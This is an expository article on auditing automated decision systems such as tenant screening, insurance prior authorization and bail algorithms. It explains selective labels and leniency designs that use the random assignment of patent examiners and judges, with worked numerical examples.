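# Using Random Assignment of Decision-Makers to Audit Automated Approval and Denial Systems

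## What is randomized, and what an audit needs to know

An automated adjudicator is a computer system that approves or refuses individual cases, or whose output largely settles the decision. Courts, insurers, lenders, landlords and benefit offices use such systems to help decide who is released before trial and who gets treatment, a loan, an apartment or a payment. An audit checks how the system's decisions affect people, how often they are wrong, and whether they treat different groups alike. For about two decades, economists have studied similar questions about human officials by using the random assignment of cases, in many courts and agencies, to judges or examiners who differ in strictness. Whether this method works for software depends on where, if anywhere, chance still enters the decision.

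In May 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, learned by email that she could not have an apartment she had applied for more than two months earlier. A tenant-screening program called SafeRent had given her a score of 324, and the management company required at least 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), Louis had a low credit score and some card debt, but she also had a reference from her landlord of 17 years, who said she paid on time, and a government voucher that would have covered part of the rent. She could not appeal, so she took a more expensive apartment where the management did not use an algorithm to score her.

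Nobody knows whether Louis would have paid her rent in the first apartment, because she never lived there. In statistics, a potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. Louis had one potential outcome if approved and another if refused, and we can observe only the second because she was refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated decision systems, explains this problem, which is usually called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The table compares Louis with three invented applicants for the same building.

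| Applicant | Score | Decision | If approved, pays the rent? | If refused, lives where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis | 324 | Refused | Unknown | A more expensive apartment |
| Applicant A | 438 | Refused | Unknown | With relatives |
| Applicant B | 447 | Approved | Yes | Unknown |
| Applicant C | 510 | Approved | No | Unknown |

The fourth column shows the problem of selective labels. In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. An auditor sees the outcome that would show whether a decision was right only for people who were approved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting, as a graduate student, for a company that wanted software to take over small-loan decisions from its loan officers. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could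 check the repayment record to see which decision was right. It had no repayment record when the software would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, so it could not tell what would happen if it lent to new people, which was part of the project's purpose.

Medicine has a version of this problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy are biased when only some patients go on to have the definitive test. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test might still show which, but a refused borrower has no repayment record to discover.

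The missing outcomes also distort what the system learns. In a small worked example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts applicants of only one type, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on their results then moves the model to the most extreme setting available, because the data contain no results from the other type to offset them.

An auditor can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes of refused people from approved people with similar files. But a judge or loan officer often sees things that never reach the file, such as a defendant's demeanor, so two people with identical files may have received different decisions for good reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this hidden information as a further problem beyond the missing outcomes, and for some measures it gives only bounds,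 meaning the range of values consistent with the data. An auditor can also ask experts what the outcomes would have been. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe because of a treatment decision. It treats the experts' answers as imperfect guesses, to be kept separate from cases with a known result.

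### Three questions that need different data

What the refusal did to Louis is a question about effects. Answering it requires both right-hand columns of the table, but with the same outcome measured for everyone, such as rent, debt, or how often they move. An auditor has to track refused applicants after the decision, which landlords and lenders have little reason to do, and find comparable applicants who were approved.

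How often the system decides wrongly is a separate matter. A landlord may correctly refuse someone who would have stopped paying and still do that person great harm, while an applicant who is wrongly refused may find something better the same week. To measure error, an audit needs a standard of correctness and, for refused applicants, the outcome if they had been approved. If the standard is a rule about present facts, such as whether a claimant meets the definition of disability, a more careful reviewer can reopen the file and get closer to the right answer, but if the standard is future conduct, no reviewer can look it up. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that institutions do not ordinarily know the right decision in each case. They list some approximations: re-reviewing a sample intensively, checking later how decisions turned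 out, and using the data on which developers tested the model.

The simplest measure of equal treatment compares approval rates between groups, and an auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group to compute it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets this measure aside because it does not depend on outcomes. But a gap in approval rates could reflect a difference in qualifications, and equal rates could conceal unequal treatment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a bail algorithm discriminates if it recommends release for white defendants more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial. The court never observes this potential outcome for anyone it keeps in jail.

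Louis and the other plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic renters with vouchers. They also said it counted debts unrelated to housing while ignoring the voucher itself. SafeRent settled for $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years, without admitting wrongdoing. Neither side could have presented records of how the rejected applicants paid rent in the apartments they were denied, because they never lived there.

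Even a complete record can mislead if it holds the wrong outcome, and randomization does not fix this. Liu and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It looked even-handed between Black and white patients when judged against costs. But Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care. Researchers found large racial disparities when they measured need more directly.

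### Agreement with past decisions, and reversals on appeal

Institutions usually have two measures that are easier to obtain. One is how often the system agrees with earlier human decisions. A system that matches loan officers in nine cases out of ten may have copied their mistakes in those nine, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the tenth. If the officers held one group to a higher standard, high agreement would suggest that the system does too. Agreement is useful for checking that software does what its designers intended, but it doesn't measure effects or error, and using it to judge the system assumes the earlier decisions were fair.

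The other number is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the inspector general of the US health department, covers 19 organizations that run private Medicare plans. Prior authorization means the insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. In June 2024, these organizations denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the organizations reversed 95 percent of those.

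The 95 percent reversal rate covers only the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed about 180 and won 171 of those appeals, while the other 820 denials were never reviewed. Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17 to 99 percent, depending on the 820. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but so may people with a persistent doctor or a relative who can handle the paperwork.

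That supposition is doubtful. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document. In its figures for 2025, large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in private Medicare plans, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent on the federal insurance marketplace. Part of that difference may come from the appeals process. When a private Medicare plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the appeal more carefully. Hardly anyone appeals an approval, so reversal rates leave out people who were approved but should not have been.

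Official accuracy rates deserve similar caution. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62 percent, and SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* disputes the figure. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found shortfalls in how the Board calculates its rate. The Board's reviewers check a random sample of draft decisions for types of error that the Board itself has defined. Random sampling is a strength because it makes the checked files representative, but it does not supply the veterans' missing potential outcomes.

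### What chance assignment adds

SafeRent left the passing score to the management company, so a similar applicant might have succeeded in another building. If an auditor compared later outcomes in strict and lenient buildings, the difference would mix the effect of the decision with differences that already existed between the tenants. Landlords do not set their thresholds at random, and applicants choose their landlords, so the two groups of tenants probably differ in income, family help and much else that no file records.

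If an office randomly assigns applications to two decision-makers, the two groups of applicants will be alike in age, health and debt, and also in honesty, luck and other traits nobody recorded, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If one group later fares better by more than chance would explain, the auditor can look for the cause in how the two decision-makers handled the applications.

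David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs*, describes a Norwegian study in which people who had been denied disability insurance appealed and were randomly assigned a judge. A strict judge (at the 10th percentile) allowed 9 percent of appeals, and a generous one (at the 90th) allowed 22 percent. If each judge heard 100 appeals, about 13 more people would win with the generous judge. If judges affect people only through the ruling, any difference in how the two groups later fared must come from the cases on which the judges differ. A study that uses the leniency of a randomly assigned decision-maker in this way is called a leniency design. Its weakness is that most people would get the same ruling from either judge, which dilutes any difference between the groups. McKenzie observes that many such studies rely on very large samples, and the Norwegian one had 14,000 applications.

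What emerges is always an average. No draw of lots recovers the missing outcome for Louis herself, only for people in her position.

### Where chance can enter

Randomization most often determines who decides a case, because offices often rotate or randomize cases for administrative reasons and researchers can use those existing assignments. The decision-maker need not be a person. An agency could divide cases at random among contractors, or between a program and its human staff.

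An agency can also randomize whether an official sees the algorithm's advice. It computes a score for every case and randomly selects which scores to show. This measures the effect of the advice, which is the practical question for anyone buying advisory software. It measures little about the decisions themselves if officials disregard the advice. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues cite, caseworkers largely disregarded a tool that suggested training and job programs for the unemployed.

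Near the cut-off, who gets approved is close to random, even though no one draws lots. Applicants A and B in the table, at 438 and 447, are probably much alike, but only one got the apartment. With enough such pairs, an auditor can compare what happened to people on each side of the cut-off. This method is called regression discontinuity. Its results apply to people near 443, so they are no guide to Louis, who was 119 points below. Some programs also draw lots among people tied at the cut-off when places run out. An institution could also vary the cut-off at random within a range, which would bring more people into the comparison.

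Finally, a lottery can approve or refuse some cases directly. This gives the cleanest evidence on the effects of a decision and, when it approves people the system would have refused, the missing evidence on error. It is also the hardest design to justify to the people affected. A lender that approves extra applicants at random bears some of the losses, but the burden of a random refusal falls on someone who would otherwise have been approved.

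A single deterministic system (one that always gives the same answer to the same inputs), applied to everyone with one fixed cut-off, rules out nearly all of this. There is no second decision-maker, and no official who may or may not see the advice. Two applicants who receive different answers always differ in something the system used. Causal comparison needs overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of each decision. Here, the chance of approval for each kind of case is either zero or one. More data would not help, because even ten million decisions under the 443 rule would include no approved tenant with a score of 324.

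Software is easier to audit than a judge in two ways. An auditor with access knows exactly which inputs the software used, so they needn't worry about hidden impressions of the applicant. And, as D'Amour stresses, anyone can run the software on old cases to see what it would have decided, which is impossible with a human. But the old cases help only because humans decided them, and their decisions differed from the software's and from one another.

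Without such cases, an auditor can still compare cases just above and below the cut-off, or compare decisions before and after the system was introduced. In Kentucky, for example, a law of June 2011 required judges to take a pretrial risk score into account. A study that Liu and colleagues summarize found that judges then became more lenient overall, and that leniency increased more for white defendants than for Black defendants at the same risk level. Before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, and new software is often introduced alongside other reforms. Kentucky's judges could depart from the score if they gave a reason, so some defendants with similar scores still received different decisions after 2011.

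## Patent examiners: measuring the effect of a grant or refusal

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, human examiners decide whether an application describes something useful, new and not obvious. Some examiners grant far more patents than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner. Economists have used these differences to estimate how a patent affects a young company, and they have debated in unusual detail how far to trust the estimates. Anyone who applies the leniency design to software will face the problems they debated.

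Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use this design. It relies on differences between decision-makers, which criminologists in New Jersey had already found among judges in 1932. The most severe judge in their data imprisoned 57.7 percent of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to his court, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6 percent.

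### How an application reaches an examiner

In 2015, the patent office received 589,410 applications for utility patents, the ordinary kind. *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2018) describes how applications reach an examiner. A contractor compares each application's keywords with a list of technology codes, which had more than 150,000 subclasses until 2013. The codes determine which art unit, a team of examiners who work on one technology, gets the application. A supervisor there then assigns it to an examiner.

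No office-wide rule governs how art units assign applications to examiners. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) reports that many art units use the last digit of the application's serial number, which is unrelated to the invention's merits, while others give each application to the first available examiner. Assignment within an art unit can therefore be close to random, and it matters which examiner an application gets. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) found that more experienced examiners cite less prior art (earlier work that counts against an application) and grant more patents.

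Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist (2020), in *What Is a Patent Worth?*, used this lottery to study startups that had filed their first application since 2001. Startups that got a patent because they drew a lenient examiner had, on average, 55 percent higher employment growth and 80 percent higher sales growth five years later. They also produced more and better follow-on inventions. The researchers think this is mainly because a first patent made it easier to raise money from venture capitalists, banks and public investors. In a brief on the same study, Farre-Mensa and colleagues report that approval of a startup's second application had no statistically significant effect on its venture funding. That fits their explanation, because investors know least about a company when it has no patents.

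But supervisors do not always assign applications at random. Some told Righi and Simcoe that an examiner's knowledge of the field was among their main criteria, along with workload and fairness to applicants. Righi and Simcoe took 2.7 million applications and tested whether those from the same subclass went to the same examiners more often than expected by chance. About 25 percent of the tests gave a p-value below 0.01, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected if assignment were random. The clustering was strongest in fields such as chemistry and biotechnology and weaker in computing.

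Specialist examiners grant fewer patents than their colleagues, which can bias comparisons between examiners. If an art unit's battery specialist is strict, and battery startups grow slowly because their products take years to test, a comparison of examiners would make refusals look responsible for the slow growth. Righi and Simcoe conclude that random matching cannot be a general justification for these studies, which need the stronger assumption that unrecorded differences in technology are unrelated to how the firms would have fared. However, they found no evidence that supervisors steer the broadest or most important applications to particular examiners, and much of the remaining imbalance disappeared when they compared applications within a subclass. Researchers can also keep only the art units whose records show that they assign applications by the last digit.

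The assignment of patent applications to examiners may be becoming less random. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good* (2022) supports the office's use of software to route applications and stresses the importance of matching each one to an examiner's expertise. Better matching may well improve examination, but it also removes some of the randomness that later studies need. An agency can therefore make its decisions harder to audit by automating a step that comes before them.

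### The estimate from two examiners

The leniency design estimates the effect of a patent by comparing startups whose applications went to lenient examiners with startups whose applications went to strict ones. Comparing startups that got a patent with those that did not would give the wrong answer, because firms with good scientists and large research budgets tend to file stronger applications and would have gone on inventing even without a patent.

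Take an invented art unit with two examiners, where a coin toss decides who gets each application. The lenient examiner grants 70 percent and the strict one 50 percent. Five years later, the firms assigned to the lenient examiner have filed an average of 3.0 further applications each, and the strict examiner's firms 2.6. These averages include every firm in each group, whether or not it got its patent. For every 100 firms, then, the lenient examiner issued 20 more patents, and the firms later filed 40 more applications. If the additional patents account for the additional applications, each patent led to two:

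(3.0 − 2.6) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.0

To see which firms this effect applies to, suppose the lenient examiner would grant everything that the strict one would. Half of the firms would then get a patent from either examiner and 30 percent from neither, so the coin toss makes no difference to them. Only the lenient examiner would grant a patent to the remaining 20 percent, the marginal cases. The whole difference of 0.4 must come from these firms, so the effect on them must average 2.0. The standard name for this average is the local average treatment effect (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*). The coin toss is the "instrumental variable" because it changes some decisions but should not affect the outcome in any other way.

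### Random assignment, relevance and exclusion

The calculation depends on four assumptions. Monotonicity is the most troublesome and needs a separate discussion. Another, random assignment, means that the choice of examiner is unrelated to the firm's potential outcomes and to how each examiner would rule on its application. In patent studies, this has to hold among applications in the same art unit and year.

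Researchers check whether applications are assigned to examiners at random by looking at things the examiner could not have changed. A patent cannot affect how much venture capital a firm raised before it applied, so using that earlier funding as the outcome should give an estimated effect of about zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues did this with 32,514 first-time applications and got −0.024, with a standard error of 0.035. Seven of their eight checks were statistically insignificant at the 5 percent level. The exception was a broad technology category, where examiner specialization would show up.

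The most important check, which uses the European Patent Office's rulings on some of the same inventions, is also among the least precise. Those rulings are the closest thing to an independent measure of the inventions' quality, but only 3,287 applications had one. The estimate was 0.013 with a standard error of 0.212, so the data are compatible with a spurious effect of 40 percentage points in either direction. That is larger than any effect of patents the researchers later found on the same scale.

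Relevance means that examiners differ in how often they grant. Anyone with the decision records can check this. If the two examiners granted 51 and 50 percent of applications, we would be dividing by 0.01, and a chance difference of 0.05 in later filings would become an apparent effect of 5.

The exclusion assumption is that the examiner affects the firm only through the decision. A firm that gets a patent must fare the same whichever examiner grants it, and so must a firm that is refused. In an example from bail hearings by Chyn and colleagues, the assumption fails if the judge who decides on detention also decides who gets a court-appointed lawyer, and the lawyer affects the case.

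Patent examiners differ in speed as well as leniency. Suppose the lenient examiner in our example also works faster, and an early answer leads every firm, granted or refused, to file 0.2 more applications. Speed then accounts for half of the difference of 0.4. The true effect of a patent is 1.0, but the formula still gives 2.0. The error is five times the effect of speed because the formula divides an effect on all the firms by the one-fifth whose decision changed.

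A researcher can test for this problem by using the months under review as the outcome. Farre-Mensa and colleagues addressed it by including review speed as a second treatment alongside the grant. This approach generally requires assuming that a patent has the same effect on every firm.

Differences between the patents themselves are harder to deal with. Before granting a patent, an examiner can narrow its claims, the sentences that define what it covers. *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (Schuster, 2023) presents evidence that the value of a granted patent varies with the examiner who happened to get the application. *Who Feeds the Trolls?* (Feng and Jaravel, 2016) found that companies that acquire patents without making products tend to buy patents granted by examiners who issue incremental patents with vaguely worded claims. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider exclusion plausible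 here because examiners make a fairly narrow decision and probably have no direct influence on a firm's later inventiveness. That seems reasonable for firms that are refused a patent, but a lenient examiner may grant a different kind of patent, and some of the measured effect of a grant may come from that difference.

### When examiners rank applications differently

We assumed above that the lenient examiner would grant everything the strict one would. This assumption is called monotonicity, and without it the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the firms in the same art unit divide as follows.

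| Who would grant the patent | Share of firms | Later applications caused by a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners | 45% | Any number |
| Only the lenient examiner | 25% | +1 |
| Only the strict examiner | 5% | +6 |
| Neither | 25% | Any number |

The grant rates are still 70 and 50 percent. Out of every 100 firms, 25 would get a patent only from the lenient examiner, and each would file one more later application as a result. Another five would get a patent only from the strict examiner, and each would file six more. These grants lead to 25 later applications under the lenient examiner and 30 under the strict one. The lenient examiner's firms therefore file 0.05 fewer applications on average, and the estimate is −0.05 / 0.20 = −0.25. This implies that patents reduce later invention, even though a patent helps every firm whose decision depends on the examiner. The error can't be detected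 from the grant rates, which haven't changed.

Monotonicity amounts to assuming that all examiners would rank the applications' merit in the same order and differ only in how much merit they require for a grant. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Examiners may weigh usefulness, novelty and obviousness differently. They may also differ in skill. For example, a strict examiner who overlooks an old publication will grant an application that a more lenient but better-informed colleague would refuse.

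The best evidence on skill comes from hospitals. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. SIEPR puts their data at more than 4 million potential cases. In an earlier version, Chan's *Selection with Skills*, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher rates of missed pneumonia among the patients they cleared. If all radiologists ranked the X-rays in the same order, from most to least likely to show pneumonia, those who diagnosed further down the list should have left fewer sick patients among the rest. The researchers attribute the result to less skilled radiologists, who know they might miss a case, consider that worse than a false alarm, and so diagnose more freely. In their model, skill explains 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions. They warn that a leniency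 design that ignores skill can give highly misleading results.

The design can still work with some disagreement about ranking if there are enough decision-makers. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose weaker conditions, including average monotonicity, which requires that for each case, the decision-makers who would approve it are more lenient on average than those who would refuse it.

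Suppose five examiners with equal caseloads grant 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent of applications. One firm would get its patent from the examiners at 80, 70 and 50 percent but not from those at 60 and 40, which violates ordinary monotonicity. Average monotonicity still holds for this firm because the examiners who would approve it grant 67 percent on average and the others grant 50, so the effect on the firm counts positively in the estimate. If only the examiner at 40 percent would approve a firm, average monotonicity fails because the other examiners grant 65 percent on average, and the effect on that firm counts negatively. With only two decision-makers, average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity, so an agency that compares one new system with one old one gains nothing from the weaker condition.

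Only one examiner decides each patent application, so nobody can count how often a stricter examiner would grant an application that a more lenient one would refuse. In some courts, however, several judges vote on the same case. Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, used their votes to examine what would have happened if each judge had decided alone.

| Court | Judges per panel | Cases | Monotonicity fails | Average monotonicity fails | Total negative weight |
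|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 11% | 0.09 |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 9% | 0.06 |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 4% | 0.01 |

How much the failures can distort the estimate depends on the last column. The estimate is a weighted average of effects whose weights add up to one. In São Paulo, some cases have negative weights totaling 0.09, so the positive weights total 1.09. In our two-examiner example, the negative weight was 0.25, which was enough to reverse the sign. If we apply the São Paulo weights to the same effects (+1 for most cases and +6 for those with negative weights), the estimate is 0.55, which is badly off but still positive. If the effects were closer together, at 0.3 and 0.6, the estimate would be 0.27, close to the 0.3 that holds for most cases.

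*Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), Sigstad's summary for general readers, treats these results as a "green light" for the method. But judges on a panel influence one another, which is one reason for caution. When two São Paulo judges sit together, they disagree in only 0.6 percent of cases, though the votes they cast when voting first imply a rate of at least 7 percent. The disagreements they suppress may not follow the same pattern as the ones we observe. Mungan's *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) also shows that in one natural model of rational judges, even average monotonicity fails unless the judges start with strong presumptions about the case.

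It's unclear whether patent examiners are more like the judges or the radiologists. They apply a legal standard, as judges do, but they must also search for prior art, and some are better at finding it than others.

### Why passing a test proves little

Researchers can test monotonicity indirectly. If two examiners each grant 60 percent of applications and rank them alike, they would grant the same ones, so the firms assigned to each should fare equally well on average. If they don't, monotonicity or one of the other assumptions must be false. Researchers also check whether examiners who are strict in one kind of case are strict in others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a test of average monotonicity, which uses random assignment to estimate the share of marginal firms that have some characteristic. An estimate below zero or above 100 percent indicates a problem. Their patent data passed,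 but they expect the test to detect only gross violations.

Sigstad tried several of the older tests on data where he already knew whether monotonicity was violated. He removed the information that linked the votes in each case, so that every vote looked like a separate case with its own judge. More than a third of the cases in São Paulo and at the US Supreme Court violated monotonicity, but the tests gave no valid evidence of this in either court. One version of a test did reject monotonicity, but it depends on an additional assumption that cannot hold in these courts. Judges who were strict about drug crimes, for instance, also tended to be strict about everything else, even though which judge was stricter often changed from case to case.

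Better statistical tests will not help much. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) examines a simple experiment with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, such as a grant or refusal. Monotonicity is violated if the treatment changes some people's outcomes from no to yes and others' from yes to no. On average across a range of similar violations, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects the violation at most 12.6 percent of the time. With 30 people split evenly between the groups, the most powerful test for any single pattern detects the violation 31 percent of the time when 18 people's outcomes change one way and 12 the other, but never when the split is 17 and 13.

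A researcher who relies on monotonicity therefore needs to know how the decision-makers work, because passing a test is not enough to establish it. With software, an auditor can give the same files to several systems and count the reversals directly.

### Many examiners with few cases each

Real studies have hundreds or thousands of examiners. The estimate is then the covariance between the examiners' leniency and the firms' outcomes, divided by the covariance between leniency and the decisions. This ratio combines all the two-examiner comparisons and gives the most weight to pairs that differ most in leniency. In practice, researchers don't know an examiner's true leniency, so they have to estimate it from the decisions in the data.

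The textbook method, two-stage least squares, uses each examiner's grant rate in the sample, which includes the application whose outcome we want to explain. Suppose an examiner granted three of five applications, one of them from an excellent startup. The examiner's measured leniency is 60 percent, but without that startup it would be 50 percent (two of four). The startup's own quality has made its examiner look more lenient. If this happens across the whole sample, strong firms will seem to have drawn lenient examiners, and the selection bias that random assignment was supposed to remove returns. In the extreme case, where every examiner has one application, measured leniency is 100 percent for each granted firm and zero for each refused one, so the method just compares granted firms with refused ones.

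As a rule of thumb, the bias is roughly the bias of the simple comparison divided by the expected F-statistic, which measures how well the examiners' identities predict the decisions. If the F-statistic is 10, about a tenth of the original bias remains, and if it is 2, about half remains. The F-statistic can be small even when examiners differ a lot, because its formula divides by the number of examiners.

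The remedy is to leave each application out when estimating its examiner's leniency. Leniency is measured relative to colleagues in the same art unit and year, so the application also has to be left out of the art unit's average. Otherwise, a grant raises that average and makes the examiner look relatively strict, which creates a new bias, usually in the opposite direction. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which Kolesár proposed in 2013, avoids both errors by estimating relative leniency from all the other applications.

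Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied UJIVE and three alternatives to the data from the patent lottery study. The table gives the estimated effect of a first patent in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome for the startup | UJIVE | Leniency as Farre-Mensa and colleagues measured it | Two-stage least squares with examiner identities | Simple comparison of granted and refused |
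|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 26.5 (2.3) | 23.2 (1.6) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Gets another application approved | 25.9 (5.0) | 25.0 (2.0) | 24.0 (1.4) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Has a later patent that others cite | 18.3 (4.9) | 21.0 (2.0) | 17.3 (1.4) | 16.4 (0.5) |

In each row, the two-stage least squares estimate lies between UJIVE and the simple comparison, as the theory predicts, and in the first row it nearly equals the simple comparison. Its small standard errors are misleading because the flaw that biases the estimate also shrinks them. Farre-Mensa and colleagues' measure, based on an examiner's earlier approvals, gives a noticeably larger effect in the first row. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that this may come from the second kind of bias, which arises when researchers adjust for art units and years.

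The main finding still holds in the re-analysis, which is that a first patent makes a startup more likely to file again, to succeed when it does, and to produce work that others cite. But we know the size of the effect less precisely than the original method implied. For filing another application, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 28 percentage points with UJIVE, compared with 22 to 31 with the original measure. The re-analysis covers later patents and citations but not employment or sales, so the growth figures of 55 and 80 percent still come from the original approach. They may well be right, but they are probably less certain than they appear.

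How an office assigns its cases also affects how much we can learn from the data. If it randomly draws an examiner for each application, a thousand applications provide a thousand draws. If it instead draws one examiner for each month's applications, a thousand applications from ten months provide only ten draws, and the calculation of leniency must leave out the whole month's batch, not just the case being studied.

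### An effect is not a verdict

The estimates describe firms whose applications would be granted or refused depending on the examiner. We cannot identify these firms individually, because each application had only one examiner, but we can estimate their average characteristics. In most respects they resembled other applicants. Among inventions that also went to the European Patent Office, about 20 percent of the borderline ones won approval there, compared with 37 percent in the sample as a whole. We would expect a lower rate for borderline applications, though the difference is not statistically significant.

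Random assignment of examiners provides no direct evidence about the effect of a grant or refusal for inventions so strong that every examiner would approve them, or so weak that none would. Estimating the effect for all applicants requires further assumptions, because it involves extrapolating to a hypothetical examiner who approves everyone.

The estimates also don't show which examiner was right about the marginal cases. Only re-examining the applications and the prior art could settle that. Under patent law, an invention must be new and not obvious, and whether a patent would help the company grow is irrelevant. A startup can use an undeserved patent to raise money and hire people, and some of its gains may come at the expense of competitors who should have been free to use the same idea. The study measures the startup's growth but not those competitors' losses.

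## New York bail judges: using human disagreement to audit an algorithm

Releasing a defendant before trial shows whether the release was a mistake, whereas issuing a patent does not show whether the invention deserved one. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law expects judges to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest. The decision therefore rests largely on predicting misconduct, and we can check that prediction only if the judge releases the defendant.

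Economists have used disagreement between judges to audit algorithms that never decided a case. Some judges release defendants similar to those other judges jail, and there are records of what the released defendants did after release. An auditor can run an algorithm on all the old case files and compare its recommendations with those records.

The main studies use data from New York City, where bail hearings usually last a few minutes. A rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts, so the judge a defendant sees depends on when and where the defendant was arrested. Arnold and colleagues study 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 268 judges. The judges released 73 percent of the defendants.

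### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced a method called contraction. It starts with the people whom lenient judges released, uses the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compares the results with those of stricter judges. In an invented example, three judges each get 1,000 defendants at random.

| Judge | Released | Committed misconduct | Misconduct rate among released |
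|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| Middle | 800 | 176 | 22% |
| Strict | 700 | 140 | 20% |

The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk, and the auditor removes the 100 riskiest. Suppose 55 of them committed misconduct. The other 800 then have 161 cases, or 20.1 percent. The middle judge also released 800 people, and 22 percent of them committed misconduct, so the algorithm chose the additional detentions better than the middle judge did. The auditor can remove another 100 people and compare the remaining 700 with the strict judge's 700.

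This calculation uses only observed outcomes. Random assignment makes the three groups of defendants comparable. The method doesn't require monotonicity, the assumption that the middle judge would release only defendants whom the lenient judge would also release.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied contraction to New York's judges and found that an algorithm could outperform some of them. Their best-known figures come from a simulation in which an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

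The algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, so the simulation goes beyond contraction and requires an estimate of how those people would have behaved. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, note that Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their evaluation under different assumptions about how often jailed defendants would have missed court relative to released ones.

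Contraction can only test policies stricter than the lenient judge's. Nobody knows what the 100 people jailed by that judge would have done if released, so an auditor cannot test a rule that releases any of them. The audit therefore tests the judge's and the algorithm's decisions together. The lenient judge jails 100 people, using whatever was visible in the courtroom, and the algorithm then picks more people to jail from the rest.

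Suppose that the algorithm, working alone and releasing 800 people, would release 30 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. It would then release 770 of the 900 people the lenient judge released and jail the other 130. If 148 of those 770 committed misconduct, the algorithm's total would be between 148 and 178, depending on how many of the 30 would have committed misconduct. That is between 18.5 and 22.3 percent of the people it releases. The middle judge's 22 percent lies within that range, so the algorithm alone might not be better. Rambachan and colleagues make this point in general terms when they describe contraction as returning a single value from the range consistent with the data.

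### A judge who releases everyone

To judge how an algorithm treats all defendants, an auditor needs some estimate of how often those in jail would commit misconduct if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because judges get their cases at random, the misconduct rate among the defendants this judge releases would be close to the rate for all defendants if nobody went to jail.

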